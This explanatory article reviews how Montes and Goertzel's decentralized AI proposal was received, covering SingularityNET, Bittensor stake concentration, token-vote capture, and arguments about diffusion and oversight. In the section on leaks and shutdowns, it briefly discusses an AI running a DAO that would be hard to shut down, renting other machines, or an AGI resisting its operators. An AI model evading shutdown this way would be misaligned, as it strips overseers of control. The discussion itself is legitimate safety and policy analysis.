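# Reception and criticism of Gabriel Axel Montes and Ben Goertzel's decentralized AI thesis

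## What the 2019 paper argued and how others have cited it

Decentralized artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that no single party controls. Its advocates usually want to build it on a blockchain, the shared record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin, as an alternative to an industry in which a few large companies own the leading models and the computers that run them. Gabriel Axel Montes and Ben Goertzel published an early academic statement of the idea in *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence* (2019), a five-page article in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. They proposed an open market where anyone could buy or sell AI services, and used SingularityNET, a market of this kind that started in 2017, as their case study.

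The paper's case study of SingularityNET is a founder's account, because Goertzel was writing about his own project. He holds a doctorate in mathematics, and VentureBeat's *SingularityNET CEO says we need to democratize AI to survive it* introduced him as chief executive and chief scientist of SingularityNET and chair of both the OpenCog Foundation and the Artificial General Intelligence Society. His stated aim is benevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Montes, the article's first author, and Goertzel call SingularityNET a "watershed project" in their abstract.

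### Distributed, decentralized, democratized

A system can have any one of these three properties without the others. Distributed AI is AI whose computation runs on many machines, whoever controls them. In *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 71 works, Kersic and Turkanovic (2024) point out that such a system can still be heavily centralized, because one company may own every machine and coordinate all the work. Their example is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a central server. The computation is distributed, but whoever runs the server controls the training. If a program on a blockchain replaces the server, the same training becomes decentralized.

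Democratization is the loosest of the three words. It can mean giving more people access to AI, a part in developing it, a share of its profits or a say in its governance, and these goals can conflict. For example, a free service reaches more users but leaves its developers less profit to share. Members who gain a vote on a service's terms may use that vote to keep other people out.

A blockchain, or distributed ledger, is a record that many computers keep together and that no single party can easily alter. *SoK*, another survey of the field (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), describes how the network groups transactions into blocks, links the blocks cryptographically into a chain, and uses a consensus procedure to agree on the current state of the record. A blockchain can also store smart contracts, which are programs that run once preset conditions are met, for instance to release a payment.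 Tokens are tradable units on a blockchain that people use to pay for services and often to vote. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group whose members manage its funds and rules through votes recorded on a blockchain.

None of these mechanisms makes a system decentralized by itself. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) strongly favour combining blockchain with AI, but their editorial, *Counterweights and Complementarities*, concedes that whether a system is decentralized depends on its design, governance and implementation.

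### The argument in the abstract

The publisher reserves the full article for subscribers. The account here rests on the public abstract, which gives the argument in outline.

Montes and Goertzel begin by arguing that investment in AI is accelerating, but "an oligopoly of centralized mega-corporations" dominates the field and serves the interests of its own stakeholders. Businesses everywhere now need AI services, and many lack the capital to develop their own. Independent developers could supply these services, but they have neither visibility nor a source of revenue. Montes and Goertzel expect this imbalance to produce inequitable outcomes, with bad consequences for humanity. They also argue that AI systems lack common standards for working together, which limits what AI can do.

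Their remedy is a market for AIs that runs on a distributed ledger. It would connect businesses and developers without a large company in between, and they argue that it would make AI and AGI development more equitable. They also argue that the market would give AIs the infrastructure to coordinate, and that this would greatly help AI evolve into "true AGI that is both highly capable and beneficial".

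The case for a marketplace is ordinary economics. Some buyers cannot afford to build what they need and some sellers cannot find customers, so a marketplace is an obvious thing to try. The step from there to AGI needs much more support. Coordination might explain why a network of AIs would become more capable, since services that call on one another can finish jobs that none could do alone, but it does not explain why the result would be good for people. The abstract does not spell out that connection, but perhaps fairness is meant to provide it, on the reasoning that an AGI with many builders and many beneficiaries would answer to more interests than one company's.

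The abstract's case for decentralization is based entirely on fairness and coordination. It does not cover misuse or security, such as a seller listing a harmful service or a buyer putting a harmless one to harmful use. The keywords are artificial intelligence, blockchain, decentralization, consciousness, ethics and governance. The abstract does not address the objection that decentralization would put dangerous capabilities into more hands, and this objection can succeed even if everything in the abstract about oligopoly is true.

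In the same year, Goertzel (2019) also addressed corporate control in *AI for Everyone*, an opinion piece for the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, but he started with personal data. He asked who owns and controls the information that trains AI systems, and answered that large corporations tend to. The journal abstract is about access to a market and does not discuss personal data.

### One purchase on SingularityNET

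Shortly before the 2019 paper appeared, *An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Lopes and Alexandre, 2018) described how the market was supposed to work. In its example, a customer wants software that detects profanity in news stories.

To sell a profanity detector on the platform, its developer must first register it with a description, a price and the network address where it accepts requests. Kersic and Turkanovic report that such projects often put the registry's rules on a blockchain and keep the longer descriptions on a separate decentralized storage network, which handles large amounts of data better.

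The customer then picks the detector from a set of suggestions and pays in the platform's own token. In 2018 that token was called AGI, after the long-term goal, and people could buy it with ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Every Ethereum transaction carries a fee, which would soon far exceed the price of a small job. SingularityNET therefore added state channels, in which the buyer sets tokens aside once, buyer and seller keep a running tally off the blockchain, and they settle on the blockchain later.

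The detector runs on the seller's computer, not on the blockchain. The customer sends a request and receives the answer, but never the model. This market therefore differs from the release of open weights, where anyone can download a model's trained parameters.

Suppose some of the stories are in a language the detector cannot handle. The platform's software sends them to a translation service and pays for the translation out of the detector's earnings. If the customer pays ten tokens and the translation costs three, the detector's developer keeps seven. The customer need not know that a second service was involved. This is what it means for one AI to hire another, and it is a small example of the coordination that the abstract's claim about AGI depends on.

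Lopes and Alexandre thought that a large enough network of such single-purpose algorithms would amount to "some sort of AGI". The example of chaining a translator to a profanity detector does not show this, because the combination only checks translated text for profanity and has no ability that the two parts lacked. General ability has since come mostly from single large models, one of which can now do both jobs in the same call. A market could still be a good way to sell specialist services, but that is a more modest claim than the one about AGI.

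Automatic hiring also needs common standards, which Montes and Goertzel complain are missing. Software cannot choose between two translation services unless their descriptions use the same terms. SingularityNET's answer is AI-DSL, a description language meant to standardize a service's inputs and outputs, the time and cost of a task, and the payment details. Kersic and Turkanovic, who completed their literature search in December 2022, describe it as work in progress.

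The decentralized part of this arrangement is the market, since no single party is supposed to own the registry, the payment system or the rules. Each model stays on its seller's machine and under its seller's control, as a large company's model does. It was still unsettled who would set the market's rules. According to the same survey, SingularityNET was still researching "liquid democracy", in which members either vote or hand their vote to a delegate, along with schemes that tie influence to contribution or reputation.

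### Who cites the paper, and for what

In August 2025, the index EconPapers listed 16 citations of Montes and Goertzel's 2019 paper. EconPapers covers economics and counts only citations from works in its own database, so the full number is probably higher. Four computing works published between 2022 and 2026 give some idea of how others use the paper. Two endorse it, one uses it mainly as a description of SingularityNET, and one mentions it in passing.

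The most favorable citations are in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022), which argues that decentralization can reduce some of AI's risks while adding others. It cites the 2019 paper once for the statement that blockchains offer a means of community governance, and again for the idea that a DAO with a diverse group of voters could adopt ethical policies that take priority in every business decision. Governance is among the 2019 paper's keywords, but its abstract doesn't mention DAOs or voting. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan all worked at Algovera, which uses blockchain to govern and fund AI projects and which paid for their research, so their approval comes from within the decentralized AI movement.

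Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Ecosystem*, write about innovation ecosystems, the networks of companies, universities, governments and investors that produce new technology. They also cite the paper twice, approvingly both times. The first citation supports the claim that when a few oligopolists monopolize core AI technology, other participants stop growing, AI's potential suffers, and the ecosystem may become unstable. The second supports the remedy, a distributed ledger that opens the door to more equitable development, in wording close to the 2019 paper's abstract. However, Montes and Goertzel blame missing standards for holding back AI's potential, whereas Zhang and colleagues blame unequal access. They add no evidence of their own in either passage. A little further on, they list difficulties with decentralized management, including delayed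 or mismatched information and flaws in the code, but they take these from other authors and do not use them to criticize the 2019 proposal.

Kersic and Turkanovic use the paper mostly as a source of facts about the field. They cite it on the concentration of AI development in data centres that single companies control, what decentralized AI is, AI-DSL and SingularityNET's governance plans. They also coded 71 works against 13 components that a decentralized AI network might need, such as a registry, a payment mechanism or a reputation system, and found 11 of them in the 2019 paper. The two missing were digital identity and model training. The absence of training fits a market that sells the use of finished services.

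The same survey comes nearest to criticism of any of the four. Kersic and Turkanovic found no proposal that combined all or most of the components and had also been proven in production. That includes SingularityNET, although they count its developer documentation among four sources that describe a full architecture on paper. But the finding applies to the whole field, and they are not hostile to it, since they write that democratizing AI will be nearly impossible without decentralization.

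Lui and colleagues give the paper the least attention, citing it as one of three references for a single claim, that centralization constrains innovation. Their affiliations include FLock.io, a company that builds decentralized AI, and the Ethereum Foundation, which partly funded their survey.

Li and colleagues make much the same diagnosis as Montes and Goertzel but do not cite their 2019 paper. They write that AI tends towards centralization because it needs data and computing power on a scale that only large companies can afford, and they give the reported cost of training the language model GPT-4, more than $100 million, as an example. Their questions for future research include how blockchain-based AI marketplaces, which Montes and Goertzel had offered as the answer seven years earlier, might address this concentration of power.

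So the approving citations are weak evidence. They show that the paper has become a convenient reference for two claims, that oligopoly in AI does harm and that a ledger-based market would help, but none of the citing authors tests either one. No direct rebuttal turned up, but four works are a small sample compared with the 16 that EconPapers lists, and three of the four come from researchers who specialize in blockchain or decentralized AI and are less likely than others to write one. Most critics of decentralized AI address the general position, so their objections apply to Montes and Goertzel only to the extent that the 2019 proposal shares its assumptions.

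## The case for decentralized AI and the evidence on who controls it

In their abstract, Montes and Goertzel argue for decentralized AI on grounds of fairness and coordination. Goertzel makes a stronger argument, about power, elsewhere. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe the software they hope will lead to AGI. Near the end, Goertzel lists some ethical beliefs he shares with many of the project's early contributors.

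He thinks that nobody can guarantee how AGI will turn out, and that humanity won't pause its development because any country that slowed down would soon fall behind the others economically and militarily. He considers good outcomes less likely if a small group, such as "the leadership of one nation or corporation", controls the first powerful AGIs than if a broader part of humanity does, partly because of the maxim that power corrupts. He concludes that decentralized infrastructure for AGI, such as SingularityNET's, has great value "if deployed and utilized correctly".

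Goertzel held this view before blockchains existed. In the late 1990s he worked on Webmind, a plan to run AI programs across the internet, and he recalls that he and others already wanted decentralized control to keep early AGIs from "centralized entities with narrow goals". In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that no method was likely to guarantee a friendly AGI, but that this left more options than holding AGI back or "plunging recklessly into the complete unknown". On his website, Goertzel says the article discusses how open source could help make AGIs treat humans well. Open source is a weaker remedy for concentrated power than the decentralized infrastructure he later adopted. It lets outsiders read and copy the code, but whoever owns the most computers can still run the largest version, an ability that decentralized infrastructure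 is supposed to spread.

The argument is plausible, but a maxim about human rulers is little help against accidents or an AI with its own goals. The argument also holds only if the infrastructure spreads control. Hyperon itself is not an encouraging example, because anyone can take its code but few people have decided what goes into it. Goertzel and colleagues write that, as of 2023, a small group of developers linked to SingularityNET and the company TrueAGI had done most of the work in a "somewhat insular manner". Goertzel concedes that OpenCog, the project behind Hyperon, had never attracted the large open-source community he wanted.

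### What a ledger could add

Clifton and colleagues suggest several ways a blockchain could make AI safer, one of which is to make votes binding. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees petitioned against the use of the company's technology in autonomous warfare, and management gave up a military contract. But the employees had no vote, so management could reverse its decision. In a DAO, a smart contract can hold the money and release it only after the members approve. This is an advantage, but the contract governs only what is on the blockchain. On a market like SingularityNET, where sellers run their own models, a vote could cut off a developer's funding but could not stop the developer from running the model.

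Clifton and colleagues also propose a permanent public record of code changes, retraining and accidents, and compare it to aviation, where shared accident data has improved safety. A blockchain would make it hard for a developer to delete an embarrassing entry, but it would not make the developer report an accident or describe it truthfully.

The third suggestion from Clifton and colleagues concerns training methods that use people's judgments to guide a model. Such a model tends to reflect the views of the people who guide it, so a more diverse group should produce a model that suits more people. But a diverse group has to be recruited, and a blockchain does not do that. Clifton and colleagues cite an informal survey of 422 DAO participants in which 79% were men between 20 and 40. Two of their examples of ethical, community-led work, EleutherAI and the Distributed AI Research Institute,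 do not use a blockchain for governance.

Carlson's *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) gives the ledger a much larger role. Carlson worries that an AGI able to reprogram itself could turn hostile within a fraction of a second, too fast for people to respond, and therefore wants smart contracts to enforce the rules automatically. The proposal's twelve "axioms" include licences for access to AGI technology, ethical rules that nobody can alter, verified identities, an audit trail, and a way to deny resources to misbehaving systems.

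Carlson derived these axioms by going through published lists of ways AI could become dangerous and asking which axioms would address each one. Identity checks, for instance, address the danger of a saboteur impersonating a programmer. Carlson finds no guaranteed solution for robots replacing human workers or, in some circumstances, for AI built to do harm. The exercise is theoretical, and many of the remedies still need working software. Making an ethical rule unalterable also doesn't make up for poor wording. Carlson uses the ledger mainly to restrict what people and AIs can do, whereas Montes and Goertzel want it to open a market, so support for one plan doesn't imply support for the other.

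### How to capture a token vote

In the simplest kind of DAO, each token carries one vote, so a rich enough buyer can take control. Suppose a DAO has issued a million tokens and the holders of 200,000 of them usually vote. Someone could buy just over 200,000 tokens, about a fifth of the supply, from holders who don't vote and then outvote everyone who does. The buyer could then vote to pay themselves the DAO's whole treasury. Clifton and colleagues warn of this kind of takeover by a coordinated group or by bots.

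They add that wallets, the accounts that hold tokens, are anonymous, and that one person can easily control many of them. If each token carries one vote, a person who splits their tokens among a thousand wallets gains no votes but looks like a thousand supporters.

Splitting tokens across wallets does more damage under voting rules meant to restrain large holders. In quadratic voting, casting *n* votes costs *n*² tokens, so a wallet with 100 tokens can cast only 10 votes. If the owner splits those tokens evenly among 100 wallets, they can cast 100 votes. The obvious defence is to check that every wallet belongs to a different person. Carlson's scheme verifies identities. Carlson considers anonymity unnecessary or unhelpful for AGI safety, but many blockchain users value it.

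### Who holds the stake in Bittensor

The most detailed measurements of who controls decentralized AI come from Bittensor, a separate network from SingularityNET. In April 2025, Bittensor was the largest decentralized AI project by market value, at about $2.1 billion. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets and all 64 active subnets, which are separate markets for particular kinds of AI work, such as translation.

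In each subnet, "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Newly issued tokens go 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's creator. Each validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it or its backers have locked up. For each miner, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts any higher score to that level. This stops a minority from inflating a friend's pay, but a group with more than half the stake can give a rival zero. The remaining validators then hold too little stake to support a higher score, so the rival earns nothing, however good its work.

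Lui and Sun found that in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held such a majority. The table gives the median across subnets for their other measures of concentration.

| Measure (median across subnets) | Stake | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% of wallets | 90% | 24% |
| Share of the top 1% of validators, among validators only | 66% | 69% |
| Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality, 1 is one owner) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
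| Herfindahl–Hirschman index (1 is one owner) | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index in the last row looks out of place, but it is compatible with the other figures. It is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares, and by the antitrust thresholds that Lui and Sun quote, anything below 0.15 is unconcentrated. The index depends mostly on the largest holders, whereas the Gini coefficient rises when thousands of wallets hold almost nothing. Eleven equal owners would produce a value of 0.09. That would be a healthy market if they were competing firms, but owners who can agree among themselves are a small group to control a network meant to belong to everyone. The validator row is probably the fairest test, since validators do the scoring, and it still shows heavy concentration.

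Counting wallets can understate or overstate how concentrated control is. One person may own several wallets, which would make control even more concentrated than it looks. But a validator's stake can include tokens from many backers, who can move them if they dislike how the validator behaves.

Growth seems to reduce concentration. Subnets with more wallets were less concentrated on the index (a correlation of −0.67), and so were older ones (−0.59). However, in some subnets with 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, fewer than 1% of wallets could still form a majority.

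Rewards also followed stake more closely than performance. Among miners, the correlation between stake and reward was roughly 0.5 to 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between performance and reward. Lui and Sun take this as a sign that the network rewards wealth more than quality. They are probably right, but they measure a miner's performance by a trust score that validators assign, not by an outside test of the miner's work.

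Their main remedy is to ignore any stake above the 88th percentile of wallets. When they applied this cap to past data, the coalition needed for a majority rose from 1–2% of wallets to about 20%. This result depends on large holders not moving their tokens. Under a real cap, they would have a strong incentive to split their tokens among wallets below the cap, so the real gain could be much smaller.

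Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they have an interest in how people view a rival network. The study's data also ends on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it values its subnets, so the results apply to the older design.

Part of the concentration may come from how such networks raise money. Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the investments, reported that Polychain, the venture capital firm that incubated Bittensor in 2019, held about $200 million of the network's token, and that a fund founded by a Polychain alumnus held around $50 million. Early backers of ordinary start-ups receive shares in much the same way.

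### SingularityNET and the token merger

None of those figures apply directly to SingularityNET, the 2019 paper's case study. The closest look at it is in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025), a review that compares the designs of AI tokens but does not measure who owns them. Holders of SingularityNET's token, by then called AGIX, had votes, but the SingularityNET Foundation also oversaw governance and led the project's strategy and its funding for the community. Token holders therefore shared power over the platform with a central body.

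Mafrur observes that projects with a foundation can carry out upgrades fairly efficiently, while fully decentralized projects may struggle to agree on them. A platform that competes with large AI companies has to change quickly, so it has a practical reason to keep a foundation and stay partly centralized.

Mafrur points out that sellers run the AI on their own servers, so a buyer cannot confirm from the blockchain that the seller ran the promised model, and checking the answer may require repeating the whole computation. Escrow and reputation scores reduce the risk of cheating but cannot guarantee a correct result. Mafrur finds usage of SingularityNET and similar platforms modest, partly because many of their services resemble ones available elsewhere, sometimes for free. A market that few people use does little to weaken an oligopoly, even if its members govern it fairly.

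In 2024 SingularityNET announced a merger with Fetch.ai, which builds autonomous software agents, and Ocean Protocol, a market for data. The three formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, and CUDOS, a smaller computing project, joined them. They planned to convert SingularityNET's token, AGIX, and Ocean's token into Fetch.ai's token, FET, and then to replace FET with a new token called ASI. In April 2025 the alliance's token still traded as FET, pending the switch to ASI. Ocean later withdrew from the alliance.

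The partners said they wanted to challenge the concentration of AI in a few large companies, and they combined separate projects under what Mafrur calls "a single economic and governance structure". Merging could serve that aim, because small projects may need to pool their resources to compete at all, and a merger dilutes anyone who was dominant in only one of the old tokens. But it also leaves fewer independent networks, and it did not keep all the partners together, since Ocean later left.

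### A vote without a market

*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 177 people using a DAO in which nobody could buy votes. The first round had 102 participants from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second had 75 blind users in the United States. Participants discussed how an image generator should respond to the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", which tends to produce a female nurse and a male executive. They then divided voting tokens among four options: keep the current model, use more information about the user, learn the user's preferences over time, or add tags to requests.

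Sharma and colleagues had participants use either quadratic or ranked voting, with voting power either equal or split 20/80. In the first round, the voting method affected how people divided their tokens (p = 0.02), although learning preferences received the largest average share under all four combinations. In the second round, the method made no clear difference. The distribution of power had no significant effect in either round when tested alone. A further analysis gave p = 0.08 for the second round, which they call significant, but the usual threshold is 0.05 and each group in that round had only 18 to 20 people.

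The clearer results are about how participants experienced the process. Those with equal power found it more decisive and worried less about unexpected outcomes. Those who used quadratic voting rated it as fairer, but lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. Overall satisfaction was high.

The experiment showed that people can use a DAO to discuss and vote on a model's behaviour, and that many of them like it. It offers no evidence about capture, because the researchers assigned the voting power and participants had no treasury to compete for. It also didn't show whether a developer would follow the result. One participant doubted it, citing commercial pressure and the effort of meeting disabled people's needs.

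### Wider access and democratic control

Even if nobody captures a token vote, it might not be democratic. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguished democratizing AI's governance from democratizing its use, development or profits. They wrote about the language of AI companies in general, not about Montes and Goertzel, but their argument closely fits the 2019 proposal.

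Seger and colleagues argue that wider use, development and profit-sharing are all forms of access, and that access is valuable only if the people it affects want it. Democracies restrict some medicines and ban some weapons, and their citizens may prefer to restrict some AI too. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which would mainly benefit pharmaceutical researchers but which others could use to design toxins. If the public voted to limit such a tool, opening it to everyone would be undemocratic. They therefore put governance ahead of use, development and profit-sharing.

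Montes and Goertzel's market would let more people develop and use AI, and perhaps share in the profits. Whether it would also democratize governance depends on who votes. Token holders are buyers, sellers and investors, so people harmed by a service may have no vote. Seger and colleagues warn that even free public consultations have a weak claim to legitimacy when participants select themselves. Token voters also select themselves, and they have to pay to take part, which makes a token vote more like a shareholder vote than a public election.

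In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that broader participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses so many resources that it creates injustices, overlooks moral problems while creating new ones, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic. His objections about duplication and resource use seem especially relevant to DAOs, which build new voting systems and ask members to follow technical proposals.

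In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight sceptical arguments of this general kind, which they consider initially plausible misconceptions. They accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks, but think it is too early to dismiss the idea. Even if they are right, this helps Montes and Goertzel only if a token market counts as democratization. People who share Goertzel's worry about concentrated power can still reject wider access as the cure. The re:publica talk *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, based on a 2026 book, criticizes the power of a small group of AI companies but calls it misguided to think that giving everyone access to AI will democratize it.

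Democratic governance may not need a decentralized platform. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites early efforts by Meta and Anthropic, both centralized companies, to involve the public in decisions about AI, and proposes a scale for judging how democratic such efforts are. But a company that consults the public can usually ignore the answer, the weakness Clifton and colleagues saw in the Google petition. Seger and colleagues favour putting questions to a randomly selected group that represents the affected population. A DAO could make such a group's decisions binding, at least over its own funds, but it would have to identify people who own no tokens and give them votes.

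## Objections to decentralization as a safety strategy

A decentralized network could be dangerous even if it avoided capture and gave a vote to everyone its AI affected. Critics worry that decentralization gives more people access to dangerous capabilities, makes AI harder to supervise and stop, and may help attackers more than defenders. Most of them write about openness or AI policy in general, so some of their objections apply only weakly to a market like SingularityNET.

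### More holders, more chances of disaster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), analyses what would happen if AI developers promptly released their source code and published freely about their algorithms and ideas. He imagines biotechnology making a destructive microorganism cheap to engineer while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. If there are many independent decision-makers, he expects someone to release it eventually, through an accident, blackmail, war or a wish for destruction. The chance of avoiding this seems to fall as more actors gain the technology. Cyberweapons, drones or something an advanced AI invents might favour attackers in the same way.

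To see how large the effect can be, suppose that *n* actors each have an independent yearly chance *p* of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them causes one in a given year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *n* and *p* in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Actors | Yearly chance for each actor | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | In ten years |
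|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 10% |

In the last row, better defences make each actor a hundred times less likely to cause a disaster, but a thousand actors are still about twice as dangerous as five were without those defences. When the total risk is small, it is roughly the number of actors times each actor's chance of causing a disaster, so defences have to improve as fast as the number of actors grows to keep the risk level.

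The formula treats *p* as fixed, but Bostrom's main concern is that openness would raise it. Developers who share the same code have smaller leads over one another. If making a system safe took six months of extra work, a developer with a lead of more than six months could do the work and stay ahead, but one with a shorter lead would fall behind. A safety measure that made the AI a hundred times slower would cause the same problem. Bostrom also expects that a large enough group of competitors would include at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

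The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Openness makes it easier for developers to build on the same code, so their systems may share a flaw. If a thousand identical systems could only fail together, the yearly chance of a disaster would be 0.1%, the same as for one system, rather than 63%, but a disaster would involve all thousand. Some people hope that many AIs would keep one another in check, but shared flaws make that less likely.

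The biggest omission is the harm that concentrated power can do, which is Goertzel's main reason for wanting decentralization. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that five actors add a 2% chance each year of one seizing lasting control, and that a thousand actors add none. With weak defences, five actors are still much safer than a thousand, with a total risk of about 2.5% against 63%, but with strong defences they are less safe, at about 2% against 1%. Someone can therefore accept the diffusion argument and still favour decentralization if they think concentrated power is a serious enough danger and expect defences to be good.

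Bostrom agrees that openness would make it less likely that one developer monopolizes the benefits of advanced AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, a commentary on the same debate, calls the fear of concentrated power justified. But Bostrom thinks openness could sometimes help a small group. If everyone has the same knowledge and the last step to a very powerful AI is a single idea, a few people could find it and get there first. If computing power is the bottleneck instead, influence would go to those who are already rich or powerful.

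He also says the world could make binding collective decisions without being ruled by a small group, and he thinks this ability might be necessary for controlling technologies that favour attackers. Openness makes both small-group rule and binding collective decisions less likely. He tentatively concludes that the political effects of openness are negative overall for someone who wants to minimize the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. However, he favours openness about safety methods and goals, and expects openness in general to be mostly beneficial in the near term.

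Bostrom points out that if developers were open now but planned to stop when AI becomes dangerous, this would weaken one of the main reasons for openness, because a policy that developers can reverse is not a credible promise to share. The dilemma is sharper for blockchain advocates, because a rule that nobody can alter makes the promise credible but also prevents anyone from closing the system when that would be wise.

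The strength of the diffusion argument against Montes and Goertzel's proposal depends on what their market distributes. SingularityNET's customers use a model without receiving a copy, so the seller can still refuse a harmful request. But a seller who does not check requests may give many people a capability they could not have built themselves, and an open market has no obvious way to keep such sellers out.

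### Leaks, shutdowns and recalls

Clifton and colleagues favour decentralized AI but describe two ways it could weaken oversight. First, if a DAO discovered techniques that might lead to AGI, it would have to share them with its voters so that they could decide whether to proceed. Any voter could then leak them to someone dangerous, and one leak would be enough. Second, they say that large groups often fail to agree on problems even when they know a solution, as with climate change, and that more voters also mean more targets for misinformation.

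A DAO could reduce the number of possible leaks by delegating votes on sensitive research. Under the liquid democracy that SingularityNET was researching, members could give these votes to a few people they trust. However, this would recreate a small group with privileged information. Members could replace the delegates but could not fully check their decisions.

The other argument is that an AI could run a DAO without any humans, selling content on the blockchain and spending the income on more data and computing power. Such a DAO would be hard to shut down because a secure blockchain has no single operator who can turn it off. Clifton and colleagues concede that this may make no difference, because people might be unable to shut down an AGI on centralized servers either.

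That concession is reasonable for an AGI that can resist its operators, but it does not help with weaker systems, which a central host can turn off. The argument also depends on where the model runs. On a market like SingularityNET, the seller could still switch the model off, although an AI with its own money might rent another machine.

In a test of central control on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. The order did not itself require a general shutdown,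 as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* noted.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) attributed the restrictions to cybersecurity concerns. Whether or not those concerns were justified, one company withdrew two models everywhere and brought them back less than three weeks later. It could not have withdrawn them if it had published the weights, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, as Khawam notes.

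The same episode supports the decentralizers' fear of state power. The administration had also issued an executive order on testing advanced models, which it described as voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order established an involuntary preapproval system, and cited as further evidence that OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a few US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion in August. Two months later, the administration still had not published the framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic uncertainties, including which models it covered.

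Unclear rules give officials room to reward or punish particular companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a pattern of case-by-case interventions. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but suspected that the administration mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic, which had insisted on safeguards for military use of Claude. Whatever the motive, customers in other countries lost access because of a decision by a government they had no say in choosing.

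SingularityNET would not have prevented such an order, because a government could order one of its sellers to stop just as it ordered Anthropic. But customers might find a similar service from a seller in another country, so they would depend less on one company and one government. For the same reason, a dangerous capability that many sellers offered would be harder to withdraw.

Central control also does little good until someone notices a problem. Bostrom suggests that developers can deceive themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its capabilities, because they get less objective feedback about safety. If so, outside experts would be especially useful for finding dangers the developer has missed, but secrecy prevents them from examining the system.

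A central developer could give outside experts access to its model without publishing it, and Bostrom thinks partial openness of that kind is desirable, but the developer could also refuse. A project that publishes everything gives outsiders access by default, although someone who finds a flaw in a widely copied model cannot make everyone who has a copy stop using it. SingularityNET does not provide such access by default, because its sellers can keep their models secret.

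### When spreading a capability helps defenders

The diffusion argument is weaker if new capabilities also help people protect themselves. Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense–defense balance. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

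One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. Let *N* be the number of flaws in a system, *A* the number that the attacker finds and *D* the number that the defenders find. If the two searches are independent, each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of being unknown to the defenders. The attacker can therefore expect this many zero days:

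*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If a system has 100 flaws and the attackers and defenders each find 10, the attackers have 9 zero days on average. That number peaks at 25 when each side finds 50, falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and reaches zero when the defenders find all 100. The defenders win in the end because the flaws run out and a flaw that both sides know is no longer a zero day.

In the model, decentralization is most useful when attackers already have a capability that many defenders lack. If attackers find 50 flaws and defenders find only 10, the attackers have 45 zero days, and giving the defenders an equally good tool would cut this to 25. But if defenders find 90 and attackers find only 10, the attackers have just one zero day, and sharing the defenders' tool with the attackers would raise this to nine.

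Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear during the period they model. In practice, programmers keep adding them, so defenders win in the long run only if they find most flaws and find them faster than new ones appear. They also treat a flaw as harmless once defenders know about it, although a user who has not installed the fix is still exposed. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps defenders.

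The pattern does not hold for every weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that firing more missiles at a warship probably keeps favouring the attacker, because defensive missiles sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if the defender fired too many. They leave attacks with pathogens, Bostrom's example, to future work.

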